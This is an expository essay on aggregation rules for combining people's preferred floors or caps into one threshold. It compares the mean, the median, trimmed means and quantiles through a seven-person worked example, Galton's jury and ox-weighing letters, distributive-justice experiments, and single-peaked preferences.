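# Combining many people's preferred floor or cap into one number

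## The problem and the rules on offer

Many principles for sharing things fairly, such as "nobody should fall below a decent minimum" or "nobody should take more than so much", leave a number open. This number is a *threshold*, called a *floor* if it sets the least that anyone gets and a *cap* if it sets the most. People who agree on such a principle often want different thresholds, but a welfare office, a grant committee or an AI system that divides a budget can apply only one at a time. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns everybody's *stated threshold*, the value each person reports, into that one number. The simplest rules take the average or the middle answer. These two rules can give very different numbers, and they also differ in whether it is in a person's interest to report their *ideal value*, the threshold they like best.

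### Floors in the laboratory

One principle with a long experimental record is to raise the average income while letting nobody fall below a floor, whose level the principle leaves open. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes 98 experiments with students in Canada, the United States and Poland. The experiments were meant to test two theories about which rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know their own place in it. The philosopher John Rawls argued that they would make the worst-off person as well off as possible, which he called the difference principle. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they would maximize average utility. Frohlich and Oppenheimer expected people to choose a mixture of the two.

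In the basic design, five students read a booklet that described four principles: maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average subject to a floor, and maximize the average subject to a limit on the gap between richest and poorest. Anyone who chose one of the last two had to fill in a dollar amount, since the choice was not well defined without it. The students took a test on the material and then made four individual choices for money, which paid $1 for every $10,000 of yearly income. After each choice they drew a slip from a bag to learn which of five income classes they were in.

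Members then had to choose a principle as a group, talking for at least five minutes, and about twenty-five on average, before voting by secret ballot. If they agreed unanimously, the principle determined which income distributions could be used to pay them; otherwise the experimenters drew at random from all the distributions. In both cases a lottery then assigned each member to an income class, so nobody could tailor the principle to a class they knew they would be in.

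A practice problem in the booklet shows how groups that choose the same principle can end up with very different distributions, depending on the number they put in the blank. The problem offered four distributions, with lowest incomes of $12,000, $13,000, $14,000 and $15,000. If the five classes are equally large (the booklet left their sizes open at this stage), the average incomes are $21,600, $20,000, $21,200 and $18,200. A group that wants the highest average above a floor of $12,000 gets the first distribution. With a floor of $13,000 or $14,000, it gets the third, and the average is only $400 lower. With a floor of $15,000, only the fourth distribution qualifies. Its average is $3,000 lower than the third's, and its top class earns $21,000 instead of $31,000.

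Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, 78 percent chose the average with a floor, ten groups chose to maximize the average alone, and one chose Rawls's difference principle. Later work reports similar results. Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020) describe the combination of a floor and the highest average as the most popular choice in laboratory experiments with real payoffs. Teng, Yang and Wang reviewed experiments that hid people's future positions from them and found little support for the difference principle. In two of the studies they cite, 13.7 percent and 9 percent of subjects behaved as it prescribes.

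The groups agreed less on the amount. Sixty-one groups named a floor in dollars, and two more, in Maryland, tied it to the mean income by a formula. The dollar floors ran from $2,000 to $24,000, with a mean of $12,169 and a median of $12,000, and the middle half lay between $10,000 and $13,000. Mean floors at the three North American sites ranged from $10,269 to $11,272, while the mean in Warsaw was $19,733. The Polish figure should be treated with some caution, because the experimenters there asked for a vote after five minutes and ended the session at the first impasse. Seven Polish groups failed to agree and so contributed no floor.

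Frohlich and Oppenheimer then examined why some groups set higher floors than others. Within North America, it made no significant difference whether the instructions mentioned justice, whether the payoffs varied a lot or a little, or whether students stood to gain money or to lose it from a credit. The cleanest of these comparisons had only three to seven groups on each side, so they could have detected only a large effect, but bigger comparisons that mixed locations also showed no significant differences. Students' social and economic backgrounds did not predict the floor either. Groups whose members expressed more support for income redistribution in a questionnaire did set higher floors, with a correlation of 0.67, and attitude and location together accounted for 57 percent of the variance.

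The study attributes the choice of principle to impartial reasoning and the size of the floor to bargaining. A high floor gives more weight to need, while a low one gives more weight to what people have earned and to their incentive to work. Students weighed these differently, so they wanted different amounts. Some warned that at $18,000 nobody would bother to get a degree, while others worried about a floor below subsistence. This haggling took up a substantial part of the discussion time.

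That makes the 61 figures less informative about individuals than they look. Each is a compromise among five students, so the students' own preferred floors probably varied more than the groups' floors did. The mean and the median were close across groups, but that is weak evidence that they would be close across individuals. The procedure also doesn't work for large numbers of people, because it relies on them arguing until everyone accepts one figure. An office that collects ten thousand answers on a form has to decide how to combine them before it reads them.

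### Seven floors and five recipients

A small example makes the alternatives easy to compare. A system divides 500 units among five recipients. Without a floor they get 15, 30, 75, 130 and 250 units, and the average share is 100. Seven people have agreed that there should be a floor, and each states one as a percentage of the average share, on a scale from 0 to 100. A floor of 20 therefore guarantees 20 units. At 0 the floor has no effect, and at 100 everybody gets the same. The seven answers, from lowest to highest, are

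10, 12, 15, 20, 50, 60, 90.

The answers fall into two groups, with a gap of 30 points between the fourth and fifth. Each of the three lowest would leave the division as it is, because the poorest recipient already has 15 units.

Recipients above the floor supply the top-ups in proportion to their shares. With a floor of 50, lifting the two poorest recipients from 15 and 30 takes 35 + 20 = 55 units. The other three hold 455 units between them, so each gives up 55/455, or about 12.1 percent, and they end with 65.9, 114.3 and 219.8. No one gives up so much that they fall below the floor. At a floor of 90, a strictly proportional contribution would take the recipient with 130 units down to 78.7, so that recipient keeps 90 and the richest gives up the rest, ending with 140.

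### Means, medians and the rules between them

The *n* answers, in increasing order, are x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ. The *mean* is their sum divided by *n*. Here the sum is 257 and *n* is 7, so the mean gives a floor of 36.7.

A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed number *t* of the lowest answers and the same number of the highest, then averages what is left:

(xₜ₊₁ + … + xₙ₋ₜ) / (n − 2t).

With *t* = 1, the rule drops 10 and 90, and the remaining five answers average 157/5 = 31.4. With *t* = 2, only 15, 20 and 50 remain, and their average is 28.3. Dropping three answers at each end would leave only 20, which is the *median*, the middle answer in the ranking. So the mean and the median are the two extremes of trimming, and the other trimmed means fall between them according to how many answers they drop.

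The median also belongs to a second family, the *quantile rules*, which pick the answer at a fixed place in the ranking. If x₁ is the lowest answer and xₙ the highest, the median of seven answers is x₄. A group that wants to lean towards generous floors could always use the fifth-lowest answer, which is 50 here. A group that wants a floor only where nearly everyone supports it could use the second-lowest, 12, since six of the seven people want a floor at least that high. For a cap the direction reverses, because a lower cap is more restrictive.

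With an even number of answers, there is no single middle one. If the person who said 90 drops out, the ranking is 10, 12, 15, 20, 50, 60, and the middle falls between 15 and 20. Statisticians usually average the two, which gives a floor of 17.5. The alternative is to decide beforehand to use either the lower or the upper of the pair. Only this second convention keeps the median a strict quantile rule, whose result is always a number somebody stated. The choice affects the outcome here, since a floor of 15 leaves the division unchanged, while 17.5 or 20 helps the poorest recipient.

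For the full set of seven answers, the five recipients end up as follows.

| Rule | Floor | Final shares |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | – | 15, 30, 75, 130, 250 |
| Median | 20 | 20, 29.7, 74.2, 128.7, 247.4 |
| Trimmed mean, two dropped at each end | 28.3 | 28.3, 29.2, 72.9, 126.4, 243.1 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 31.4 | 31.4, 31.4, 72.1, 124.9, 240.2 |
| Mean | 36.7 | 36.7, 36.7, 70.3, 121.9, 234.4 |
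| Fifth-lowest answer | 50 | 50, 50, 65.9, 114.3, 219.8 |

Everyone's preferences are the same in both rows, but the poorest recipient gets nearly twice as much under the mean as under the median. The second-poorest, who has 30 units, is above the floor under the median and helps pay for it. Under the mean, the same recipient is below the floor and receives a top-up.

### Galton's juries and councils

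The statistician Francis Galton posed the problem in "One Vote, One Value", a letter to *Nature* in February 1907. He considered two common cases, a jury fixing an amount of damages and a council or committee deciding how much money to set aside for some purpose. Each member has a figure in mind, and all members should have equal authority, but the group must settle on one figure. Karl Pearson, Galton's biographer, summarizes the letter in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*.

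Galton chose the median because a majority would vote against any other figure as too low or too high. In the example of seven floors, the four people who said 10, 12, 15 and 20 would vote to lower any floor above 20. The four who said 20, 50, 60 and 90 would vote to raise any floor below 20. The mean of 36.7 would lose four to three against a slightly lower floor. At 20, three people want a lower floor and three want a higher one, so neither side has a majority.

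Galton also complained that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", as Pearson quotes him in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*. In a mean of seven answers, each person moves the result by a seventh of any change in their own figure, however extreme that figure already is. If the person who said 90 had said 20 instead, the mean would have fallen by ten points, from 36.7 to 26.7, and the median would not have changed. When a jury assesses a broken leg, some figures may be wild, but someone who wants nearly equal shares holds a recognizable view about justice. Galton's vote-counting argument is the better of his two because it does not require anyone to call that view unreasonable.

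The 1907 letter was not his first attempt. At a meeting of the British Association in Dover in 1899 he had already proposed a way for juries and committees to find the median without asking anyone for an exact sum. The chair names two amounts, A and a larger one B, and counts hands three times: for less than A, for something between A and B, and for more than B. Galton assumed that the opinions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with median *m* and standard deviation σ. The share of hands above B then gives the number α of standard deviations by which B exceeds the median, and the share below A gives the corresponding number β for A. So B = m + ασ and A = m − βσ, and eliminating σ yields

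m = (αA + βB) / (α + β).

The method spares people a hard question, since they only have to judge whether a sum is too big or too small. But it depends heavily on their preferred sums following a bell curve. If the seven people in the example are asked about 18 and 55, three prefer a sum below 18, two prefer one between 18 and 55, and two prefer one above 55. The formula then gives a median of about 26.9 instead of the true 20, because the preferred sums cluster at two ends.

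A week after the jury letter, Galton published the article that made the subject famous. About 800 people at a livestock show in the west of England had paid to guess the dressed weight of an ox. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis 2014) quotes Galton's appeal to "the democratic principle of 'one vote one value'" in support of the middlemost guess, or median. That guess was 1,207 pounds, within one percent of the actual 1,198. The mean was closer still, at 1,197 pounds, as Galton (1907) reported in a further letter that March, though readers often take the result as a victory for the median.

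*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) treats Galton's ox-weighing competition as one instance of a much wider problem, in which a group forms a joint judgment on one or many issues. It finds that the median does better overall than averaging, though the median also has difficulties. The competition is a doubtful guide to floors and caps, because someone could check the ox's weight, but no one can measure a decent minimum. Where people disagree about the floor because they value different things, accuracy is no longer a reason to choose one rule over another, and only the argument about majorities remains of Galton's case.

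Galton himself insisted on this distinction in the March letter, which he wrote partly to correct a reader who thought he was comparing the median and the mean as statistical tools. He replied that his main point was about voting. He again proposed that juries and councils openly adopt the median, and added that it has a practical advantage. Removing any one answer shifts the median by only half a place in the ranking, but may change the mean of a small group a great deal.

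The seven floors support this at one end but not at the other. Without the person who said 90, the mean falls from 36.7 to 27.8, while the median, taken as the average of the middle pair, falls only from 20 to 17.5. Without the person who said 10, the mean rises by about four and a half points, to 41.2. The median again moves only half a place in the ranking, but this puts it in the middle of the gap between the two camps, so the floor jumps from 20 to 35.

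## What each rule does when everyone answers honestly

Suppose everyone honestly states their ideal value. Any floor the group sets will be too low for some people and too high for others. The choice between the mean, the median and the other rules then depends on how much it matters that the floor differs from people's ideal values, by how far, and in which direction.

### Distances and squared distances

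In the example of seven floors, a floor of 20 is 10, 8, 5, 0, 30, 40 and 70 points from the seven people's ideal values. The total of 163 points is the lowest that any floor gives. Raising the floor to 21 moves it a point further from four people (those at 10, 12, 15 and 20) and a point closer to the other three, so the total goes up by one. Lowering it to 19 also moves it further from four people and closer to three. The same reasoning works for any odd number of answers. Raising the floor reduces the total distance as long as more than half of the people want a higher one, and lowering it does so as long as more than half want a lower one, so the total is lowest at the median.

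The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances, Σ(xᵢ − c)², where *c* is the floor. The derivative with respect to *c* is −2Σ(xᵢ − c), which is zero when *c* equals Σxᵢ/n. The squared distances add up to about 5,633 at the mean of 36.7, compared with 7,589 at the median. The unsquared distances add up to 179.7 points at the mean, compared with 163 at the median.

Squaring gives much more weight to people far from the result. With a floor of 20, the person who wants 90 accounts for 43 percent of the total distance but 65 percent of the total squared distance. So the mean makes sense if being 40 points from your ideal value is four times as bad as being 20 points from it, and the median makes sense if it is twice as bad. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Franz Dietrich and Christian List treat both as members of a family of rules that minimize the sum of |xᵢ − c| raised to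 some power *q* of at least 1. A power of 1 gives the median, and a power of 2 gives the mean.

The same mathematics appears in forecasting, where the best single figure for an uncertain quantity depends on how errors are penalized. Gneiting (2009) explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that a forecaster should give the mean of the probability distribution if the penalty is the squared error, and the median if it is the absolute error. Gneiting simulated three people forecasting a volatile asset price 100,000 times. A statistician knew the process behind the price and always forecast its mean, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. On squared error the statistician had the lowest average penalty, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist. On absolute error the pessimist was slightly ahead of the statistician, at 0.96 against 0.97, because the distribution was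 so lopsided that its median was less than half its mean.

That decision is harder for floors than for forecasts because it requires comparing how much different people mind, which a list of seven numbers doesn't show.

### When too low is worse than too high

Both sums treat a floor ten points too low as just as bad as one ten points too high. Many people would disagree, since a low floor may leave someone without enough to eat, while a high one takes a modest amount from people who have more. Suppose instead that each point below a person's ideal value counts twice as much as each point above it. For someone with ideal value *x*, the penalty for a floor *c* is then 2(x − c) if the floor is too low, and c − x if it is too high.

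Raising the floor from 20 to 21 adds one unit of loss for each of the four people who answered 20 or less and removes two units for each of the three who answered more, so the total loss falls by 2. The same is true of each further point up to 50, because nobody's answer lies between 20 and 50. Each point beyond 50 adds one unit for five people and removes two units for two people, so the total rises by 1. The best floor is therefore 50, where the total loss is 243, compared with 303 at the median of 20.

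More generally, let *a* be the cost of each point too low and *b* the cost of each point too high, and let *k* of the *n* people have ideal values at or below the current floor. Raising the floor a little is worthwhile as long as

a(n − k) > bk, or equivalently k/n < a/(a + b).

The best floor is therefore the lowest answer at which the share of people at or below it reaches a/(a + b). With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, this share is two-thirds, and the answer is called the two-thirds quantile. Two-thirds of seven is 4.67, so the best floor is the fifth-lowest answer. If *a* and *b* are equal, the share is one-half and the rule is the median again. If the threshold is a cap and setting it too high does twice as much harm as setting it too low, the same formula gives the one-third quantile.

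The same floor is often best over a range of ratios. In the example, 50 is the best floor for any ratio of *a* to *b* between 4/3 and 2.5, while the median of 20 is best for any ratio between 3/4 and 4/3. Someone who proposes a floor of 50 therefore doesn't have to show that a low floor is exactly twice as bad as a high one, though someone who defends the median does have to maintain that a low floor is at most a third worse.

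Squared distances can be lopsided too. The resulting rule is an *expectile*, a kind of average in which the answers above the result get a different weight from those below it. With a weight of two for the answers above, the seven floors give

(10 + 12 + 15 + 20 + 2 × (50 + 60 + 90)) / 10 = 45.7.

This is nine points higher than the ordinary mean, a much smaller change than the one from 20 to 50.

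An office that gives extra weight to the harm a low floor does to poor recipients risks counting that harm twice. Someone who asks for a floor of 20 has presumably already considered what a low floor does to the poorest recipient and decided that 20 is enough, so the extra weight overrides their judgment. The extra weight is easier to justify if people themselves mind a floor that is too low more than one that is too high. The office could ask them, but it would need to do so before anyone knew which floor would result.

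### Majorities and minorities

Galton argued for the median because a majority would vote down any other figure. That argument doesn't depend on how much anybody minds. A majority would vote down the two-thirds quantile, since four of the seven people consider a floor of 50 too high. The quantile's advantage is that only two people consider 50 too low. An office that uses it has to be prepared to overrule a majority because the minority would otherwise lose more.

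One objection to the majority argument is that it ignores how far everyone else is from the median. The median would still be 20 if the three people who want 50, 60 and 90 wanted 21, 22 and 23 instead, or if all three wanted 100. The mean would be 17.6 in the first case and 51 in the second. A defender of the median can reply that this is what an equal vote means, since ordinary elections also give no extra votes to people who feel strongly. That reply is persuasive when people win on some issues and lose on others, but much less so when the same people lose every time.

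In *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, Renault and Trannoy (2003) argue for averaging mainly because it gives minorities some influence over the result. They consider a community that has to divide school funds between Arabic and Hebrew schools, where each family cares about only one kind. Under majority rule, the larger group's schools get all the money, although both groups pay taxes. Under averaging, each vote from the smaller group moves some of the money to its schools. They argue that this matters for stability as well as fairness, because a minority that the voting system ignores may stop cooperating or turn to violence.

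Some tax systems already work like an average. In the Canadian provinces of Ontario and Saskatchewan, for example, households could choose whether their property taxes went to the public school board or to a separate one. Each board's share was the average of the households' choices, weighted by how much tax each household paid. This rule is less equal than the simple mean because households with expensive homes have more influence.

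Renault and Trannoy define a minority as a group whose ideal values all lie on one side of the median voter's. A change of rule protects the minority if it brings the result closer to the ideal value of the group's middle member. Their theorems concern people who vote strategically, but the definition also works for honest answers. In the example, the people who want 50, 60 and 90 form a minority whose middle member wants 60. Switching from the median to the mean protects this minority because it reduces the distance between the result and 60 from 40 points to 23.3.

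However, the people who want 10, 12 and 15 are also a minority of three under this definition, and switching from the median to the mean moves the result from 8 to 24.7 points away from their middle member's answer. The mean is better for the high side here because its members are further from the median than those on the low side. If the answers were 10, 40, 50, 80, 85, 88 and 90, the mean would be better for the low side for the same reason. Averaging is therefore best understood as a compromise between camps based on their size and distance from the median. Whether it protects the people who most need protection depends on which camp they are in. In a dispute about floors, for example, the minority that wants a low one may be the richest recipients.

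### Wild answers

The more extreme an answer is, the further it pulls the mean, so a single absurd answer can ruin the result. A rule's *breakdown point* measures how well it withstands such answers. It is the smallest share of the answers that someone would have to replace with arbitrary numbers to push the result beyond any limit. *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces the concept to a 1968 dissertation by Hampel.

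One bad answer can break the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n. For the median, *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) gives ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With seven answers, these are 1/7 and 4/7. *On a Fast, Robust Estimator of the Mode* notes that trimmed means fall in between. Quantiles other than the median do too. Dropping one answer at each end gives 2/7, because the rule can discard one absurdly high answer but not two. Dropping two at each end gives 3/7. The fifth-lowest answer also breaks at 3/7, since three absurdly high answers would take the top three places.

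This matters if people type their answers into a form that accepts any number. If the person who wants 90 accidentally types 900, the median stays at 20, but the mean becomes 152.4 percent of the average share, a floor that no division of the 500 units can satisfy.

On a scale from 0 to 100, though, nobody can move the result of any of these rules arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather note that knowing the range in advance can raise the breakdown point to 1. A more useful measure is then how far one person can move the result. One person can move the mean of seven answers by at most 100/7, or about 14.3 points, but can move the median by as much as the whole scale. If the person who wants 10 says 100 instead, the mean rises by 12.9 points, from 36.7 to 49.6, but the median rises by 30, from 20 to 50.

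### A gap in the middle

The median moves so far here because of the gap between 20 and 50. An even smaller change of opinion has the same effect. If the person who wanted 20 now wants 50, the rules give these results.

| Rule | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 36.7 | 41.0 | 4.3 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 31.4 | 37.4 | 6.0 |
| Trimmed mean, two dropped at each end | 28.3 | 38.3 | 10.0 |
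| Median | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Fifth-lowest answer | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Under the median, one person's change of mind more than doubles what the poorest recipient gets. A trimmed mean that drops more answers depends more on each one it keeps, so it is also more sensitive to a change in the middle. The fifth-lowest answer is stable under this change, but it lies on the edge of the same gap and would have fallen by 30 points if the person who wants 50 had come to want 20 instead.

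Davies and Gather give an example of the same weakness with six numbers: 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, followed by the same three numbers with a large amount λ added to each. The usual median, halfway between the middle pair, grows without limit as λ grows. Nothing in the numbers shows which half a statistician should treat as good data and which as contamination. In a group divided over what is fair, neither half is contamination, and the median falls in whichever camp has one more member.

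If a group is divided, an office that asks only a sample of its members can also get a median far from that of the whole group. Suppose 52 percent of a large population want a floor of 20 and 48 percent want 50, so the population median is 20. In a random sample of 101 people, there is about a one-in-three chance that most want 50, which makes the sample median 50. Even with 1,001 people, the chance is about one in ten. The sample mean varies much less. The population mean is 34.4, and the standard error of the sample mean, its typical distance from that value due to chance, is only 1.5 points with 101 people and half a point with 1,001.

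The general formulas show why. With a large sample of size *n*, the standard error of the mean is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. For a smooth distribution, that of the median is approximately

1 / (2f(m)√n),

where f(m) is the density of answers around the median *m*, or roughly how crowded that part of the scale is. If the answers follow a bell curve, the median's standard error is about 25 percent larger than the mean's, which is a small price for its resistance to wild answers. If they have one sharp peak and long tails, the median can even be the more precise of the two. But if the median falls where hardly anyone's answer lies, f(m) is close to zero and the error becomes very large.

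People like round numbers, so their answers tend to cluster. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments the median floor was exactly $12,000, which is unlikely to come from precise calculation. Clustering can make the median jump when only a few people change their answers. Suppose that out of 101 people, 30 say 10, 22 say 20, 25 say 50 and 24 say 80. The median is the 51st answer, which is 20. If two people move from 20 to 50, the median becomes 50. Clustering can also make the median very stable. If 41 people had said 20, with 30 below them and 30 above, 21 of them would have to move to 50 to change the median.

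Rounding also makes the median less precise. If everyone rounds to the nearest ten, the median is always a multiple of ten and may be up to five points from its unrounded value. Asking more people doesn't remove this error. In the mean, upward and downward rounding largely cancel out. With 100 people and evenly spread rounding errors of up to five points, the error in the mean is typically about 0.3 points. This advantage disappears if people tend to round in the same direction, for instance because the form gives 25 as an example.

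### Percentages, logarithms and money

People may also disagree about which steps are equal. One person might consider the step from 10 to 20 equal to the step from 80 to 90. Another might consider it equal to the step from 40 to 80, because both double the guaranteed amount. To average on the second person's scale, the office would take the logarithm of each answer, average the logarithms and convert the result back. This gives the seventh root of the product of the seven answers, which is 26.7 instead of 36.7. The median of the logarithms is the logarithm of 20, so the median floor is still 20.

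The wording of the question can hide the choice of scale. Instead of asking for a floor, an office could ask how many units the better-off recipients should give up in total. The three lowest floors require no transfer, and those of 20, 50, 60 and 90 require transfers of 5, 55, 75 and 150 units. The mean transfer is 285/7, or 40.7 units, which is enough for a floor of 42.9. Changing the question would thus raise the floor by about six points, even though the seven people's opinions are the same. The median transfer is 5 units, which is again enough for a floor of 20.

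Dietrich and List use this to say when averaging is meaningful. If it is arbitrary whether to measure the strength of an earthquake on a linear or a logarithmic scale, the average of several experts' estimates has no meaning apart from the scale. Averaging temperatures is meaningful if Celsius, Fahrenheit and Kelvin are the only reasonable scales. Converting between them only involves multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant, so averaging before or after the conversion gives the same temperature. The median and the other quantile rules only use the order of the answers, so they work even if people choose between words such as "minimal", "modest" and "generous", which can't be averaged.

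For floors, an office can therefore safely switch between percentages of the average share, units, and dollars at a fixed price, because these are proportional to one another. It can't safely switch from floors to transfers. Before using the mean, it has to decide whether people's satisfaction depends on the floor or the transfer, and people may not agree about that.

Gneiting showed that a quantile remains the best choice if each distance |xᵢ − c| is replaced by |g(xᵢ) − g(c)|, where *g* is any increasing function, such as the logarithm. So the median minimizes total distance whether people think in points, ratios or money, as long as they all use the same scale. The median can depend on the scale only when the number of answers is even and the middle two are averaged. If the person who wants 10 drops out, the middle two are 20 and 50, and the median is 35 on the ordinary scale but 31.6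 on the logarithmic one.

### Preferences and estimates

So far, each answer has been a preference about where the floor should be. But a stated threshold can also be an estimate of a fact, such as the lowest income on which a household can feed itself, and it is often a mixture of the two. Some of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students warned that a high floor would discourage people from getting a degree, which is a factual claim that evidence could show to be false. Evidence alone, however, can't settle how much a society should sacrifice to guarantee a decent income.

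If the answers are estimates of a true value, the best rule is the one that comes closest to it. The standard example is Galton's ox, which favours the mean even more than his published figures suggest. For *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis went back to Galton's working papers in London. The median of the 787 usable entries, the 394th, was 1,208 pounds rather than the published 1,207, and the organizer's letter gave the dressed weight as 1,197 pounds rather than 1,198. Galton's handwritten draft had the right median but the wrong weight, and it gave an error of 11 pounds, which didn't match the difference between them. Wallis thinks Galton noticed a problem and corrected the wrong number.

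With the right figures, the median was 11 pounds too high, while the mean of 1,197 was correct. Trimming made the result less accurate by moving it towards the median. Karl Pearson had already found, in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, that the midpoint between the upper and lower quartiles, 1,199 pounds, was closer than the median.

This result comes from only one ox, and the exact hit involved some luck. Pearson calculated a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, which gives the mean of 787 guesses a standard error of about 2.2 pounds even if the crowd had no bias. The guesses were also lopsided, with the lower quartile 46 pounds below the median and the upper quartile only 28 above it. The low guesses pulled the mean down to the true weight. With a different animal, or a crowd that erred more on the high side, lopsided guesses might have pulled the mean away from the true weight.

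More importantly, the competition had features that a vote about fairness lacks. In *Vox Populi* (1907), Galton emphasized that the judgments were "unbiassed by passion", that the sixpenny fee discouraged jokes, and that the prizes encouraged everyone to do their best. He thought the average competitor was about as well qualified to judge the ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues. F. H. Perry-Coste objected in a letter, *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum* (1907), that most entrants in such competitions were probably butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle. His point weakens Galton's comparison with voters, but a competition among experts wouldn't be a good model for a vote on preferences either.

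The choice of rule also made little difference for the ox. The mean and the median differed by less than one percent because the guesses clustered around a single peak. Averaging guesses works when people make different mistakes about the same thing, because the mistakes partly cancel out, but people who want different floors may not be mistaken at all.

Theorems about how groups can find the truth have the same limitation. Spiekermann's *Jury theorems* calls the existence of an objectively correct alternative their main metaphysical assumption. Dietrich and List prove such a theorem for the median. They assume that people judge independently and equally well, and that each person has less than a 50% chance of overestimating the true value and less than a 50% chance of underestimating it. The probability that the median is correct then approaches 100% as the group grows. Dietrich and List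 consider these assumptions very unrealistic, mainly because people share evidence and so make the same mistakes. They add that if people tend to err in one direction, a quantile chosen to offset the bias does better than the median.

An office might therefore use a quantile above the median because people underestimate what a household needs, or because they mind a low floor more than a high one. The second reason works for preferences but can give bad results for estimates. Suppose that underestimating the weight of the ox had been twice as bad as overestimating it. The two-thirds quantile of the guesses lies between 1,225 and 1,230 pounds in Galton's table, around 30 pounds too high. A small upward adjustment to the mean would have been enough, because the mean of 787 guesses was far more precise than a typical single guess.

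## When preferences over a threshold have a single peak

Galton's argument about majorities assumes that people who consider a floor too high would vote for a slightly lower one. This is a safe assumption if people like a floor less the further it is from their ideal value. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*, because a graph of how much someone likes each value rises to a single peak and then falls.

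Stated exactly, a person with ideal value *p* has a single-peaked preference if they prefer *b* to *a* whenever

a < b ≤ p or p ≤ b < a.

Single-peakedness only restricts how a person ranks values on the same side of their peak. Someone who wants 50 has to prefer 40 to 30 and 60 to 70, but they can rank 30 and 60 either way. They may mind a floor that is too low much more than one that is too high, or the reverse. Preferences based on absolute, squared or lopsided distance from the peak all satisfy the condition, and people in the same group can differ both in their ideal values and in how they judge distance from them.

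The condition therefore allows a lot of disagreement, but it also rules out many rankings. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, explain that *m* values on a line have 2^(m−1) single-peaked rankings. On a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, that makes 1,024 of the nearly 40 million possible rankings. Of the single-peaked rankings, 252 put 50 first. A ranking is single-peaked exactly when it has no *valley*, which is a value that someone likes less than both some lower value and some higher one.

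### Black's theorem

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if everyone's preferences are single-peaked, the median ideal value beats every other value in a head-to-head majority vote. Suppose the number of people *n* is odd, the median ideal value is *m*, and the alternative is a lower value *a*. At least (*n* + 1)/2 people, a majority, have an ideal value of *m* or more. Moving from *a* to *m* brings each of them closer to their ideal value without passing it, so they vote for *m*. If the alternative is higher than *m*, the same argument applies to the people whose ideal value is *m* or less.

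With an even number of people, several values can tie for first place. If the ideal values are 10, 12, 15, 20, 50 and 60, no floor between 15 and 20 loses to any other floor, and any two floors in that range tie three to three.

People's ideal values are enough to identify the winning floor, but not how a majority would rank the others. In the example of seven floors, the people who want 10, 12 and 15 prefer 15 to 50, and those who want 50, 60 and 90 prefer 50. The person who wants 20 has the deciding vote, and could prefer either 15 or 50 and still have single-peaked preferences.

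If everyone's preferences have a single peak and the number of people is odd, the majority's ranking can't contain a cycle. Suppose three floors did form a cycle, so that each lost to one of the others. One of the outer floors would then beat the middle one and lose to the other outer floor. Any two majorities share at least one person, and that person would rank the middle floor below both of the others, which is impossible with single-peaked preferences.

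### Principle and self-interest

Someone who judges floors by principle probably has a single peak. Elkind and colleagues remark that it would be surprising if a politician's favourite income tax rate were 20 percent, the second favourite 70 and the third 40. A person who weighs the benefit of a higher floor against its burden on others has one peak if each further point adds less benefit and more burden than the last. One exception may be someone who thinks that a floor is only worth having if people can live on it, and that help should otherwise be left to charities. This person would rank a small floor below both a generous one and none at all.

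Recipients who judge floors by what they themselves receive are a more serious problem. For the recipient who starts with 30 of the 500 units, floors of up to 15 change nothing. Between 15 and about 29, the recipient helps to top up the poorest, and a floor of 20 reduces their share by 30 × 5/485, or about 0.3 units. Their reduced share equals the floor at 29.1, and above that they receive the floor itself, so a floor of 40 gives them 40 units. They therefore rank a floor of 40 first, 0 second and 20 last.

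The same thing happens to everyone between the poorest and the richest. Each recipient gets the larger of the floor and what remains of their original share. The remaining share falls as the floor rises, until the floor exceeds it.

| Starting share | Best floor | Worst floor | Units at the worst floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 0 to 15 | 15 |
| 30 | 100 | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| 75 | 100 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
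| 130 | 0 to 15 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| 250 | 0 to 15 | 100 | 100 |

Three of the five recipients like floors in the middle of the scale less than floors on either side, so their preferences are not single-peaked. The other two are indifferent between floors from 0 to 15. Strictly speaking, this also breaks the definition, but it is harmless because all those floors produce the same division.

Self-interest undermines the single-peak assumption for floors but not for caps, at least if the recipients below the cap share the excess in proportion to what they have. Each recipient then ends up with either the cap or their increased share, whichever is smaller. The recipient with 130 units gains as the cap falls from 250 to 171.1 units, at which point they have 171.1 units, and loses as it falls further. Each of the five recipients' preferences has a single peak, and their ideal caps are 100, 111.1,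 138.9, 171.1 and 250 units.

Uncertainty about one's own position removes the problem for floors as well. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five recipients expects 100 units whatever the floor. Raising the floor only moves units from people above it to people at it. A person who dislikes risk therefore prefers a higher floor to any lower one that affects the division, and has a single peak at 100. The lottery in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments created this uncertainty, but a welfare office that surveys its current clients can't assume that they face it.

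### Private alternatives

Valleys can also appear when people can opt out of a public service. The standard example is a guaranteed level of spending per pupil in public schools. Suppose a household has an income of 100 and pays 0.8 in tax for each unit of public spending per pupil. Its score for each outcome is the amount it has left for other things multiplied by the amount its child's school spends per pupil. Without public schools, it spends 50 on a private school and keeps 50, for a score of 2,500. If public spending is 20, it pays 16 in tax and still does best with a private school, spending 42 and keeping 42, for a score of 1,764. If public spending is 60, it pays 48 in tax and uses the public school, for a score of 52 × 60 = 3,120. The household therefore prefers public spending of 60 to none, and none to 20.

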